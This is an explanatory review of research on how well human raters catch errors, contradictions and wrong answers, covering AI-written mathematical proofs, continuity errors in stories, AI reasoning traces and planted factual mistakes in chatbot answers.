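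Noticing faulty logic also gives readers only limited protection against deception. Overall, deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. An explanation with a false premise can still be logically valid, and a reader who checks only whether the conclusion follows will accept it.

### Experts who grade AI proofs

Missing steps have become an urgent problem for mathematicians because AI models write long, fluent proofs and seldom indicate that they are stuck. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 77 research-level problems. The mathematician who wrote each problem grades the AI answers from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete), without knowing which model wrote them, and marks particular kinds of error, such as incorrect logic or an invented result.

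Several mathematicians graded the same text for some of the answers. They gave exactly the same score in 56.2% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.40, and came within one point of each other in 89.6%. They agreed on whether an answer contained incorrect logic only 66.7% of the time, the lowest figure for any of the yes/no marks, where tossing coins would produce 50% agreement. So even specialists who broadly agree on how far an answer gets can disagree about whether its reasoning is faulty.

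Judges agreed much more often in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 5,062 AI-written proofs of competition problems. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They labelled each proof correct or incorrect and justified the label in writing. They could also abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain.

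Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Overall, 43% of the proofs in the collection were correct. If the proofs graded by both judges had a similar share of correct ones, kappa would be about 0.8, twice the figure for the research-level problems.

Several differences between the tasks could explain this. Most of the competition problems were at high-school level, and judges often had an official solution to compare with. Dekoninck and colleagues also wrote instructions on how many omissions a correct proof may contain, the issue on which Weber's mathematicians had disagreed. They refined these instructions after a trial in which four judges graded about 300 proofs. Later in the project, judges also saw a list of possible gaps from an AI model, which may have drawn their attention to the same places.

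Most of the remaining disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and clearer instructions could not prevent that. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate each judge's error rate, *p*, from the agreement:

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, and solving the equation gives an error rate *p* of about 5%. This assumes that the judges err independently, so the true rate is higher if they tend to miss the same gaps.

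The most prominent recent case involves proofs that no competition judge could grade in an afternoon. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal model had proved. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, went through 18 assessments of the ten chapters and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result that had survived later checking. They sort reviewers' findings into four kinds:

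- A confirmed error is a false statement, a step that does not follow, or a claim with a counterexample.
- An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification for someone else to verify it.
- An expository omission is a missing derivation that a reader can recover without changing the claim.
- Incomplete verification means that the reviewer did not check deeply enough to reach a verdict either way.

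Proof 6 contains a confirmed error. "The Gap" is an unresolved gap unless the reader is allowed to use the theorem about primes, in which case it is an omission. If a form offers only "correct" and "incorrect", a rater who could not follow a step has to approve or reject it and cannot record that the verification was incomplete.

In a typical omission, chapter 10 of OpenAI's manuscript describes a calculation as "direct" and leaves it out. The audit includes a request for the steps but does not treat their absence as a mistake. In chapter 6, a reviewer reported an apparent error in a formula for the probability of failure. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar above one symbol, which changed failure to success. The objection was correct for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after checking the original page.

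The two reviews of chapter 8 found no errors but differed on how much revision it needed. One recommended minor revisions, and the other recommended major ones because the analytic steps were too compressed for a reader to verify independently. A computer has checked formal versions of all ten results, so the disagreement is about whether the written proof gives human readers enough detail to follow it.

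## Why do readers miss contradictions in stories and long texts?

Readers miss contradictions mainly because they compare each new sentence only with the earlier details it brings to mind. If nothing seems wrong, they assume they have understood. In one experiment, students looking for contradictions between neighbouring sentences missed 11% of them in the easiest condition and 62% in the hardest. Most of those who missed one still said they had understood the text well.

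This is surprising, because both halves of a contradiction are usually there on the page, unlike a missing warrant.

### What counts as a contradiction

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, define a **continuity error**, the kind of plot hole in which a story contradicts itself. Take all the statements in a story, set one aside and assume that the others are true. If they imply that the one set aside is false, it is a continuity error. With *F* for the whole set of statements and φ for the one set aside:

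(*F* without φ) ⇒ not φ

In the Titanic answer, the statements about the "first voyage" and the "earlier Atlantic crossings" both meet the definition, because each implies that the other is false.

In standard logic, a contradiction implies every other statement, so under this definition one contradiction would make every sentence of a novel count as a continuity error. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that this is too harsh, because people can still make sense of a story after a small detail changes.

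Many contradictions also depend on something the reader believes. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, yet reporters spend the film trying to find out what his last word meant. This is a contradiction only if we assume that nobody hears the last words of someone who dies alone. Sclar and colleagues therefore extend the definition to include readers' beliefs, as long as those beliefs hold in the world of the story.

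They use the philosopher David Lewis's account of fiction to decide which beliefs hold. For example, Sherlock Holmes lives on Baker Street, so he lives closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo. Conan Doyle never needed to write this, because readers have no reason to think that the map of Holmes's London differs from the real one.

Genre affects which real-world beliefs readers apply to a story. In a fairy tale, a horse can talk to its owner without surprising anyone. But when AI models rewrote old fairy tales in a present-day setting, they sometimes kept such a scene without having any character react, which no longer made sense.

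Careful readers can also disagree because they know different things. In the 1997 film *Titanic*, Jack talks about fishing on Lake Wissota. Viewers will object only if they know that the lake is man-made and dates from 1917, five years after the ship sank.

Some contradictions do little harm. Dr Watson has a war wound in his arm in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in the next, and readers can still enjoy both stories. The literary scholar Marie-Laure Ryan distinguishes harmless plot holes like this one from "unbridgeable" ones that damage the plot. One of her unbridgeable examples is that the wolf in "Little Red Riding Hood" could have eaten the girl when they first met in the forest. Sclar and colleagues count both types as errors, which is reasonable in a test of detection. But in an ordinary rating task, a rater might notice the inconsistency about Watson's wound and still reasonably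 give the story full marks.

### The size of the search

A text of *n* sentences contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of sentences. The two sets of stories that Sclar and colleagues used average 731 and 2,703 words, or about 40 and 150 sentences at 18 words a sentence. A 40-sentence story has 780 pairs and a 150-sentence story has 11,175, so the longer stories have less than four times as many words but about 14 times as many pairs. A reader who spent two seconds checking each pair for a contradiction would need 26 minutes for a shorter story and more than six hours for a longer one.

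Some contradictions appear only when a reader combines three statements. For example, a train can't leave at noon, take two hours and arrive at one o'clock, although any two of those statements are compatible. A text of 40 sentences contains 9,880 possible sets of three sentences, and a text of 150 contains 551,300.

Even checking every pair of sentences wouldn't reliably separate flawed stories from sound ones. Sclar and colleagues tested this with a small language model trained to recognise when one sentence contradicts another. It flagged every flawed story, but its overall accuracy was 53%, which implies that it also flagged about 94% of the sound ones. Sentences that seem to contradict each other out of context are often consistent within the story. For example, a dragon can be asleep on one page and chase a prince on the next if someone wakes it in between.

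*What you read vs. what you know* (van Moort, 2022) describes a leading model of reading in which each sentence automatically calls up related information from memory. The reader links the new information to the old and checks the link against whatever else is readily available. This takes little effort, but the check leaves out any earlier statement that doesn't come to mind.

### Readers who think they have understood

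In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 psychology students short texts about the Black Death, inflation and political media. Each student read one consistent text and two in which the last sentence contradicted the one before it. Half of the students read each text as a single paragraph, and the rest read the same paragraph after two introductory ones.

The students knew to look for contradictions, and an experimenter had shown them two in a practice text. They could take as long as they liked and had the whole text in front of them. They wrote down the sentence numbers of any contradiction they found and explained it, then rated their understanding from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an **illusion of knowing** when a student missed the contradiction but rated their understanding 3 or 4.

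According to one text, the Black Death left landlords with far fewer serfs to work for them. According to the next sentence, it also killed many nobles, which freed serfs to move around and so increased the number of available workers.

| Text and form of the contradiction | Missed | Missed, with understanding rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, worded as known information | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph, worded as new information | 32% | 15% |
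| Three paragraphs, worded as known information | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs, worded as new information | 62% | 51% |

Wording made a large difference to whether readers noticed the contradiction. In the text on political media, the paragraph described erratic changes in public opinion. One version of the last sentence referred to "this stability", as if the text had already mentioned it, while the other introduced stability as a new conclusion. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers look back for a match when a sentence presents something as known, but add new information to what they have read without looking back. The "new" versions also placed the contradiction inside an argument that made sense by itself, so the grammar may not explain the whole effect.

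The two extra paragraphs made contradictions harder to find even though the contradictory sentences were still next to each other. Glenberg and colleagues think that a longer text gives readers more ideas to connect the last sentence to, and that many of those connections don't reveal the contradiction. Their experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of position, because the contradiction always came at the end.

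The students were worse at detecting contradictions in longer texts, not simply more reluctant to object. They detected 79% of contradictions after one paragraph and 51% after three. In the sound texts, they wrongly objected to one of the last two sentences 15% of the time after one paragraph and 19% after three. Together, these rates mean that sensitivity (d′) fell by half, from roughly 1.8 to 0.9.

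A few careless students were probably not to blame either. Six of the 47 students who read the longer texts had the illusion both times, about as many as we would expect if all the students were equally prone to it. This check is crude because each student read only two flawed texts, but it suggests that a developer who removed the worst readers would still see many misses.

The students' ratings of their own understanding did little to show who had noticed the contradiction. Students gave a rating of 3 or 4 in 80% of the cases where they found the contradiction and in 68% of the cases where they missed it. Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume they understand until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar word. A missed contradiction doesn't prompt them to question that assumption. *Comprehension monitoring strategies for the detection of contradictions in Science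 texts* similarly found that students' ratings of how well they understood physics texts often poorly reflected their actual understanding.

An earlier, unpublished study by Glenberg and colleagues used a 1,600-word introduction to a topic in visual perception. A late passage contradicted something readers could infer from the earlier passages. About 95% of readers were confident that they understood the late passage, and in interviews afterwards none said they had noticed the contradiction and kept quiet about it. However, fewer than half had been confident about the middle passage, so many may not have understood enough of the text to make the inference.

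### How one side of a contradiction disappears

Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, found that many readers failed to notice contradictory statements even in brief paragraphs. When these readers later recalled the text, they often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither. Others explained the contradiction away.

Otero and Kintsch simulated these results with Kintsch's construction-integration model of reading. In the construction stage, the reader builds a loose network of statements from the text and from memory. In the integration stage, statements that support each other become more active and statements that conflict suppress each other, until the network settles. The statements that remain active form the reader's understanding of the text.

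A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one statement can vanish. Suppose that statements A and B contradict each other, that the rest of the text gives each a support of 1, and that each loses half of the other's activity:

*a* = 1 − 0.5*b*

*b* = 1 − 0.5*a*

A and B both settle at about 0.67, so both stay in the reader's mind and the reader has a chance to notice the clash. If A fits the reader's idea of what the text is about, and the reader gives it a support of 2, the solution is *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. B is no longer in the reader's mind, so the reader has nothing to compare A with.

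Readers normally give more weight to important statements, and without this they would remember a story only as a collection of details. Otero and Kintsch argue that people who miss contradictions do this too strongly, trusting their overall interpretation or prior beliefs more than the sentence in front of them. Their simulation shows that this can produce the misses without a separate fault, such as skipping the sentence, but it doesn't prove that people's minds work this way.

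Explaining a contradiction away differs from missing it, because the reader may have noticed the problem. Sclar and colleagues found an example in an AI summary of a fairy tale. In the original, a dragon falls asleep for a year, then its brothers wake it and it chases the prince. The summary left out the waking. A generous reader will assume that something woke the dragon, much as mathematicians supplied the missing theorem in "The Gap". The reader may then give the summary credit for coherence that the reader supplied.

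### Slowing down without noticing

Other experiments seem to show that readers are good at detecting contradictions. In one story, Henry and Arthur walk through a park and watch some men play either cards or chess, depending on the version. Several sentences later, Arthur wants to go back to the chess game. People typically take longer to read that sentence and the next one in the cards version.

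Readers also react to contradictions when they can see a whole text at once and look back. Van Moort recorded people's eye movements and found that contradictions disrupted their reading almost immediately. Contradictions of what readers already knew disrupted reading for longer than contradictions of the text itself. If raters react the same way, a statement that contradicts something they know should slow them down for longer than two statements that don't match.

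But readers can slow down at a contradiction without noticing it. *Text validation* (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023) first confirmed that people read inconsistent sentences more slowly. When people then had to judge whether such sentences were consistent with the story, they overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. In a third experiment, which turned the sentences into direct questions, people did about as well on the inconsistent ones as on the consistent ones. So they had taken in the earlier information and could use it when asked directly, but, as with the Moses illusion, they often didn't apply it.

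*What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text* distinguishes between children who don't have both statements in memory and children who have both but never compare them. The second explanation better fits the adults in experiments by Singer and colleagues, who propose that readers first check a text passively, and that this check can slow them down without making them aware of a problem. Van Moort describes another theory with a similar distinction, in which readers detect inconsistencies routinely but need effort and motivation to try to resolve them.

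Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, repeated the judgment task online with 180 people recruited through Prolific. Each person read 20 stories of about 16 sentences and judged every sentence as it appeared. They caught 57% of the inconsistent target sentences and wrongly objected to 4% of the consistent ones. Pictures of the earlier scene made no difference.

These rates give a d′ of about 1.9 and a bias *c* of about 0.8, so people were fairly sensitive to contradictions but very reluctant to call a sentence inconsistent. Frick and Schüler point out that the task may have encouraged this reluctance, because nearly every sentence and both practice stories were consistent. Seven people pressed the "consistent" key for every sentence, and the researchers kept them in the analysis.

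With the same sensitivity and no bias, people would have caught about 83% of the contradictions and objected to 17% of the sound target sentences. That isn't clearly better, because if the 17% rate held for all sound sentences, each story would draw two or three false objections. When contradictions are rare, a reader who is reluctant to object makes fewer mistakes overall but misses more of the flaws that a researcher wants to find.

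After people had read all the stories, Frick and Schüler asked them a question about each one, such as which game the men had been playing. Among those who had read a contradictory version without pictures, 66% chose the first detail (cards), 19% chose the later one (chess) and 12% chose both. This is close to what Otero and Kintsch found in their recall test, and it suggests that most people had not reconciled the two sentences by imagining two games. If an AI answer gives a wrong detail first and the right one later, many readers may therefore remember the wrong one.

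Readers also objected where there was no contradiction. In two further experiments, one group read versions that at first mentioned only "a game". When the chess game appeared later, these readers judged it inconsistent about a quarter of the time, although chess is a game. Some people apparently took "inconsistent" to mean "not mentioned before".

Reading more slowly may help people notice contradictions. *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* found that people told to read slowly were more likely to spot a discrepancy than people told to read quickly. But they were comparing a text with their memory of an event, and finding two incompatible sentences in one text may be harder or easier.

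### English majors and planted plot holes

The stories in these experiments are much shorter than most of the fiction that raters read. Sclar and colleagues used fairy tales, myths and other old stories of up to about 1,200 words, and planted contradictions in some of them:

1. An AI model divided each story into three acts and listed facts established in the first.
2. It scored how much each fact mattered later on, and the researchers kept those of middling importance. Changing a trivial fact would have had no effect, and changing a central one would have produced nonsense.
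3. A second model rewrote the story as if the fact were false.
4. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. An AI model checked whether the changed lines contradicted the first act, and the story went forward only if it agreed in at least four of five attempts.
6. At least three people judged each proposed contradiction, and the majority decided. Of about 300 stories, 207 passed.

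In one Irish tale, some girls give the narrator a meal and leave, and he never sees them again. In an altered version, they are still there when two men carry in a corpse.

Other cases are less clear. In a passage about King Arthur's court, Sir Launcelot is gentle and generous at first, but a line added near the end describes him as aloof and hungry for glory. Many years have passed in the story by then, so a reader could reasonably conclude that he has changed.

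Nine undergraduates studying English read 50 stories. They had to decide whether a story contained a continuity error and, if so, identify the sentences that contradicted each other. Each story received three verdicts. The students earned $5 per story, for an estimated 15 minutes of work, with a 30% bonus for accuracy above 70%, so they had good reason to read carefully.

The students' accuracy was 76%. Of the stories they flagged, 84% were flawed (precision), and they flagged 64% of the flawed stories (recall). If half of the stories were flawed, as in the full collection, the students also flagged about 12% of the sound ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a *c* of about 0.4, so they leaned towards finding nothing wrong. With 150 verdicts from nine people, the true figures could differ by several points.

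Sclar and colleagues also scored whether the students had found the right contradiction, and the students scored only 68%. This measure gives full credit for recognising a sound story, so the result implies that they located the problem in only about half of the flawed ones. In roughly a quarter of the cases where they correctly called a story flawed, they therefore pointed to the wrong sentences. A researcher who collects only yes/no verdicts would count these cases as successes.

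The answer key also had errors. It treated the original stories as free of plot holes, but AI models sometimes objected to them, and human checkers upheld eight of 37 such objections from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers removed those stories before calculating the final scores. When a reader seems to raise a false alarm, the reader may have found a real plot hole.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students' 76% accuracy in early 2025 but made different mistakes. It flagged more of the flawed stories than the students did (83%), and far more of the sound ones (about 31%). The models sometimes mistook a bluffing character or a piece of fairy-tale magic for a contradiction. The students rarely did this, and their mistakes came mostly from overlooking details. Those models are several generations old, so the scores don't show what current AI can do.

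Sclar and colleagues suggest that the students overlooked details because their working memory was limited. However, van Moort found that working memory capacity made no difference to how contradictions affected reading. Both may be right, because van Moort measured disruption to reading, while the students had to find the contradiction and report it.

The experiment can't show whether literary training helps, because no untrained group did the same task. The 19 Prolific workers who checked the planted contradictions had a much easier job, since they saw each proposed error with an explanation. We also can't compare the students with Frick and Schüler's participants, who judged one sentence at a time in much shorter stories. Studying English may teach people to attend to character and genre, which would fit the students' few misreadings, but most people already know that animals can talk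 in fairy tales. An English degree also gives students more practice in interpreting stories than in checking their continuity. Sclar and colleagues didn't test copy editors or film script supervisors, who check continuity for a living.

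## Does showing an AI's reasoning help people spot wrong answers?

Seeing the reasoning helps people spot a wrong answer when they can easily check the steps. AI reasoning traces are often too long or technical for that, and the evidence that they help is weak. People who see an AI's reasoning tend to trust the AI more, even when they are no better at judging its answers.

Seeing an AI's reasoning could help people a lot, because a logical leap or contradiction in it may expose a mistake that the answer alone wouldn't show, but readers often miss these. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, long explanations raised people's confidence in an answer without helping them tell whether it was right.

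### False trust and accuracy

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, define **false trust** as the share of the answers people judge correct that are in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

A rater with low false trust can still judge poorly. Suppose two raters each see eight answers, four right and four wrong. The first accepts one right answer and rejects the other seven. Her false trust is 0%, but she has rejected three right answers, so only five of her eight verdicts are correct. The second accepts all four right answers and two wrong ones. His false trust is 33%, but six of his verdicts are correct.

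False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *w* be the share of its answers that are wrong, and let *a*<sub>R</sub> and *a*<sub>W</sub> be the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. Then:

false trust = *w* *a*<sub>W</sub> / [*w* *a*<sub>W</sub> + (1 − *w*) *a*<sub>R</sub>]

People who accept 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones can barely tell them apart. Their false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 47% if half of the AI's answers are wrong, but only 9% if one in ten is. A low figure may therefore reflect the AI's accuracy rather than readers' ability to spot wrong answers.

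### Hard exam problems

Palod and colleagues asked 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had studied these subjects but would rarely be able to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

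The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. AI models wrote the summaries and arguments.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | False trust | d′ | c |
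|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The last two columns give sensitivity (d′) and bias towards approval (*c*), calculated from the published acceptance rates.

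False trust was highest when people saw no reasoning at all, which complicates the paper's headline claim that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it. That is plausible, but it also implies that the explanations gave people useful information.

In the paper, people who saw the trace accepted far more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. They were also as accurate as people who saw two-sided arguments. These results conflict with the paper's other conclusions, that traces make people accept answers regardless of correctness and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The first conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since that argument raised acceptance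 of both right and wrong answers, though mainly of right ones.

Two-sided arguments had the best result for anyone who mainly wants to avoid approving mistakes. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments, and their bias *c* was almost unchanged, whereas they were more inclined to approve answers when they saw the trace. But if only one answer in ten were wrong and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, accuracy would be higher with the trace (about 72%) than with two-sided arguments (about 66%).

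The sample is too small to rank the conditions. The gap between 53.8% and 60.4% amounts to about 13 verdicts out of 200. Even if every verdict were independent, the true difference could plausibly be between 3 percentage points in the opposite direction and 16 in this one. Verdicts from the same person are probably not independent, so the result is even less certain.

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who said they immediately knew the answer were 80% accurate when shown no reasoning, 64% with the trace and 62% with two-sided arguments. Those who thought they might solve it with more time were 47% accurate when shown no reasoning, 62% with the trace and 64% with two-sided arguments. Reasoning may help people who are unsure and distract those who already know the answer, but these groups are even smaller.

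### More trust without better performance

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, ran a much larger experiment and found no gain in performance from showing reasoning. They had 559 people in the United States solve ten logic problems modeled on the LSAT, the law school admission test, with help from an AI chatbot. The chatbot answered five of the ten correctly, so a person who copied all its answers would have scored 5.

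| | Answer only | Answer and summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two groups, because both used OpenAI's GPT-5. The summary raised trust but not performance, and the groups were large enough that a true benefit of more than about a quarter of a problem is unlikely. People who saw summaries took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for those who saw only answers, but the summary group also had extra questions to fill in.

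The full-trace group solved fewer problems, but this doesn't show that longer reasoning harms performance, because the group also used a different model. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues switched to gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that shows its full reasoning. They also hid its final answer behind a button to encourage people to think first. The two models did equally well on the chosen problems, but the smaller one may have explained its answers less clearly or handled follow-up questions worse.

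Seeing the AI's reasoning did not help people tell which of their own answers were right. In every group, people were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The AUC of their confidence ratings, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.59 both with answers alone and with summaries, and 0.56 with full traces. People who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting overestimated their scores more, which the researchers link to processing fluency.

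Participants' comments suggest that many didn't use the reasoning to check anything. About 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group relied mainly on the AI for answers. Another 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out an answer first and compared it with the AI's. Some found the full traces too long, and one asked the model to "dumb it down".

### Reasoning that people can follow

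Raw reasoning traces are hard to read. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had 100 people rate reasoning on a 5-point scale. The questions were about a list of facts from a person's career, such as which employer the person worked for while also working for a particular university. The raters were split into four groups of 25, and each group rated five examples of one type: DeepSeek R1's own traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or short traces built by a fixed rule. The rule-built traces named the kind of time relation in the question and quoted the relevant fact.

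People who read R1's traces rated the statement that they could follow each step without confusion at 3.46 on average, compared with 4.54 for summaries and 4.84 for the rule-built traces. They also rated the mental effort at 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the rule-built traces. Bhambri and colleagues didn't test whether anyone found an error, so the ratings measure whether people thought they could follow the reasoning. People can misjudge this, as did the students who read flawed proofs and contradictory paragraphs.

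In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people called the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the raw trace in only 56.5%. Their verdicts were less accurate when they found the trace helpful (55.8%) than when they didn't (66.7%). With two-sided arguments, their verdicts were more accurate when they found the arguments helpful (64.0%) than when they didn't (50.9%). The published percentages imply that people accepted about 84% of the wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and about 22% when they didn't. Some of this difference may come from the order of the questions, because people rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it.

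Flaws that are easier to check do affect people's decisions. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people an AI's answers to simple factual questions, with either a sound or a flawed rationale. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI answered no in both versions, but in the flawed one it placed Miami in California.

When the rationale was sound, people's average trust in the answer was 4.09 out of 5, and they accepted 94% of answers. When it was flawed, those figures were 3.81 and 86%. The answers themselves appear to have been correct throughout, so people were right to accept them even when the reasoning was bad. Someone who knew that Miami is in Florida, for example, could reject the rationale and still accept the answer. The experiment therefore shows that sound reasoning raises trust, but not that reasoning helps people catch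 wrong answers.

A single sentence about the AI's confidence affected whether people accepted its answers at least as much as a flaw in its reasoning did. People accepted 96% of answers when the AI said it was certain of its reasoning, and 84% when it said it was unsure. These statements didn't depend on whether the reasoning was sound, so they could change how readily people accepted an answer but couldn't help them judge the reasoning.

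### Wrong answers that people could have checked

In Shaw and Nave's experiments (*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 2026), people often followed an AI's wrong answers to short problems they might have solved themselves. The problems came from adapted versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

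Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved seven such problems, and most of them could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale. Shaw and Nave use the term **cognitive surrender** for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, and they apply it to every case in which a person followed a wrong answer.

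When people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time. In 19.7% of cases they rejected it and found the right answer, and in the other 7.1% they rejected it but still got the problem wrong. Following a wrong answer doesn't prove that a person surrendered to the chatbot, because some people would have thought of the same tempting answer themselves and taken the reply as confirmation.

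In the first experiment, the chatbot changed people's answers. People without it solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, even though they consulted it on only about half of the problems. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%.

Pay and feedback helped people reject wrong answers. In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. When the chatbot was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). These rates imply that the paid group was better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ of about 1.2, against 0.3) and had only a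 slightly weaker bias toward accepting advice (*c* of 0.8, against 1.0).

The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback because the same people received both. This matters when hiring raters because a developer can pay more for open-ended rating but, if there is no answer key, can't tell raters after each text whether they were right. Even with both pay and feedback, people followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers.

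People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short reasoning test, or who enjoyed difficult thinking more, were less likely to. Shaw and Nave had no group that saw the chatbot's answers without a rationale, so their experiments don't show whether the rationales made people more likely to follow wrong answers.

### Ability and willingness to check

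Much of the difference between these results comes from how hard the answers were to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier experiments with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A reader can check from memory where Miami is, but checking a trace for a physics exam problem may take as much knowledge as solving it. The graduates in Palod and colleagues' experiment therefore had to judge largely by how convincing the reasoning seemed.

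According to the review of earlier experiments in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may also help people spot wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support a claim.

But people don't always check an answer, even when checking is easy. The bat-and-ball problem takes one addition to check, and pay and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers to problems of this type. Arguments against an answer might also prompt people to check it, by giving them a specific doubt to look into. Palod and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but their experiment was too small to establish it.

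A faulty step in an AI's reasoning doesn't prove that its answer is wrong. Bhambri and colleagues trained small AI models to write short reasoning traces that a program could check, and the models often reached the right answer after a wrong trace or the wrong answer after a right one. A step may also have had no influence on what follows it, and readers may be unable to tell this from the text. Raters grading the reasoning should still mark the fault, but raters grading the answer need other evidence.

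*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes three abilities that showing reasoning might support: understanding how the steps fit together, finding the faulty step, and trusting the answer to the right degree. The experiments described here mostly measured trust and final verdicts, and their main results don't cover whether people could find the faulty step. This omission matters because people can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, just as the English students sometimes correctly judged a story to be flawed but picked out the wrong sentences.

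People who can't follow an AI's reasoning should be able to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when they had a financial incentive to be accurate. The experiment used an AI designed to be almost always wrong, so the effect could be larger or smaller with a reliable one. A rater who feels the same pressure may approve reasoning they haven't understood, and the developer will have no way to tell that approval from one based on a real check.

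## How do experts and untrained raters differ in checking facts?

Experts usually catch more false factual statements than untrained raters, but they still miss some and often disagree about which statements are false. Some experts do better because they already know the facts, others because they decide to check or know how to. Professional fact-checkers judged unfamiliar medical websites much better than history professors did, although neither group had medical training.

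### Planted errors in everyday answers

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared how much different flaws lower an answer's ratings. Wu and Aji chose 40 questions that need no special knowledge, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer. The versions were either correct or had one minor factual error, about three minor factual errors, about three major ones, spelling mistakes, or grammatical mistakes. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those where GPT-4 had left out the intended flaw.

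The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones included bad advice. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Pairing the versions in both orders produced 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji divided these among 377 Mechanical Turk workers, who judged about 14 each. For each comparison, workers had to wait 20 seconds before choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200 comparisons. They needed a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but no knowledge of the subjects or experience in checking facts, so "well-educated readers" describes them better. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also judged the answers.

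The table gives Elo ratings, which start at 1000. A version rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
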